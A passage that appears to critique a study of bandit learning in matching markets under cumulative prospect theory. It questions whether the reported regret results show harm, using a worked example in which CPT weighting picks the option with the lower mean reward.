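These are worst-case bounds, and the experiments don't show how much of the loss occurs in practice. Kunisetty and Ghosh used a gentler weighting function with α equal to 1, and all their markets were synthetic. In one, with two players and four options, they set the rewards so that CPT and the mean led to different matchings. Over 100 runs, the CPT algorithm's regret levelled off, while the mean-based algorithm's regret kept growing. They conclude that ignoring CPT is harmful.

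That conclusion depends on measuring welfare by CPT value. Suppose one option gives a reward of 1 with a 10% chance and another gives 0.2 with a 90% chance. Under the weighting function from the experiments, their CPT values are 0.21 and 0.16, so a CPT player chooses the first option, even though its mean reward is 0.10 and the second's is 0.18. The second option is worse for her if CPT value is what matters to her, but if she cares about her earnings over many rounds, an agent that copies her weighting earns her 44% less than one that picks the second option.
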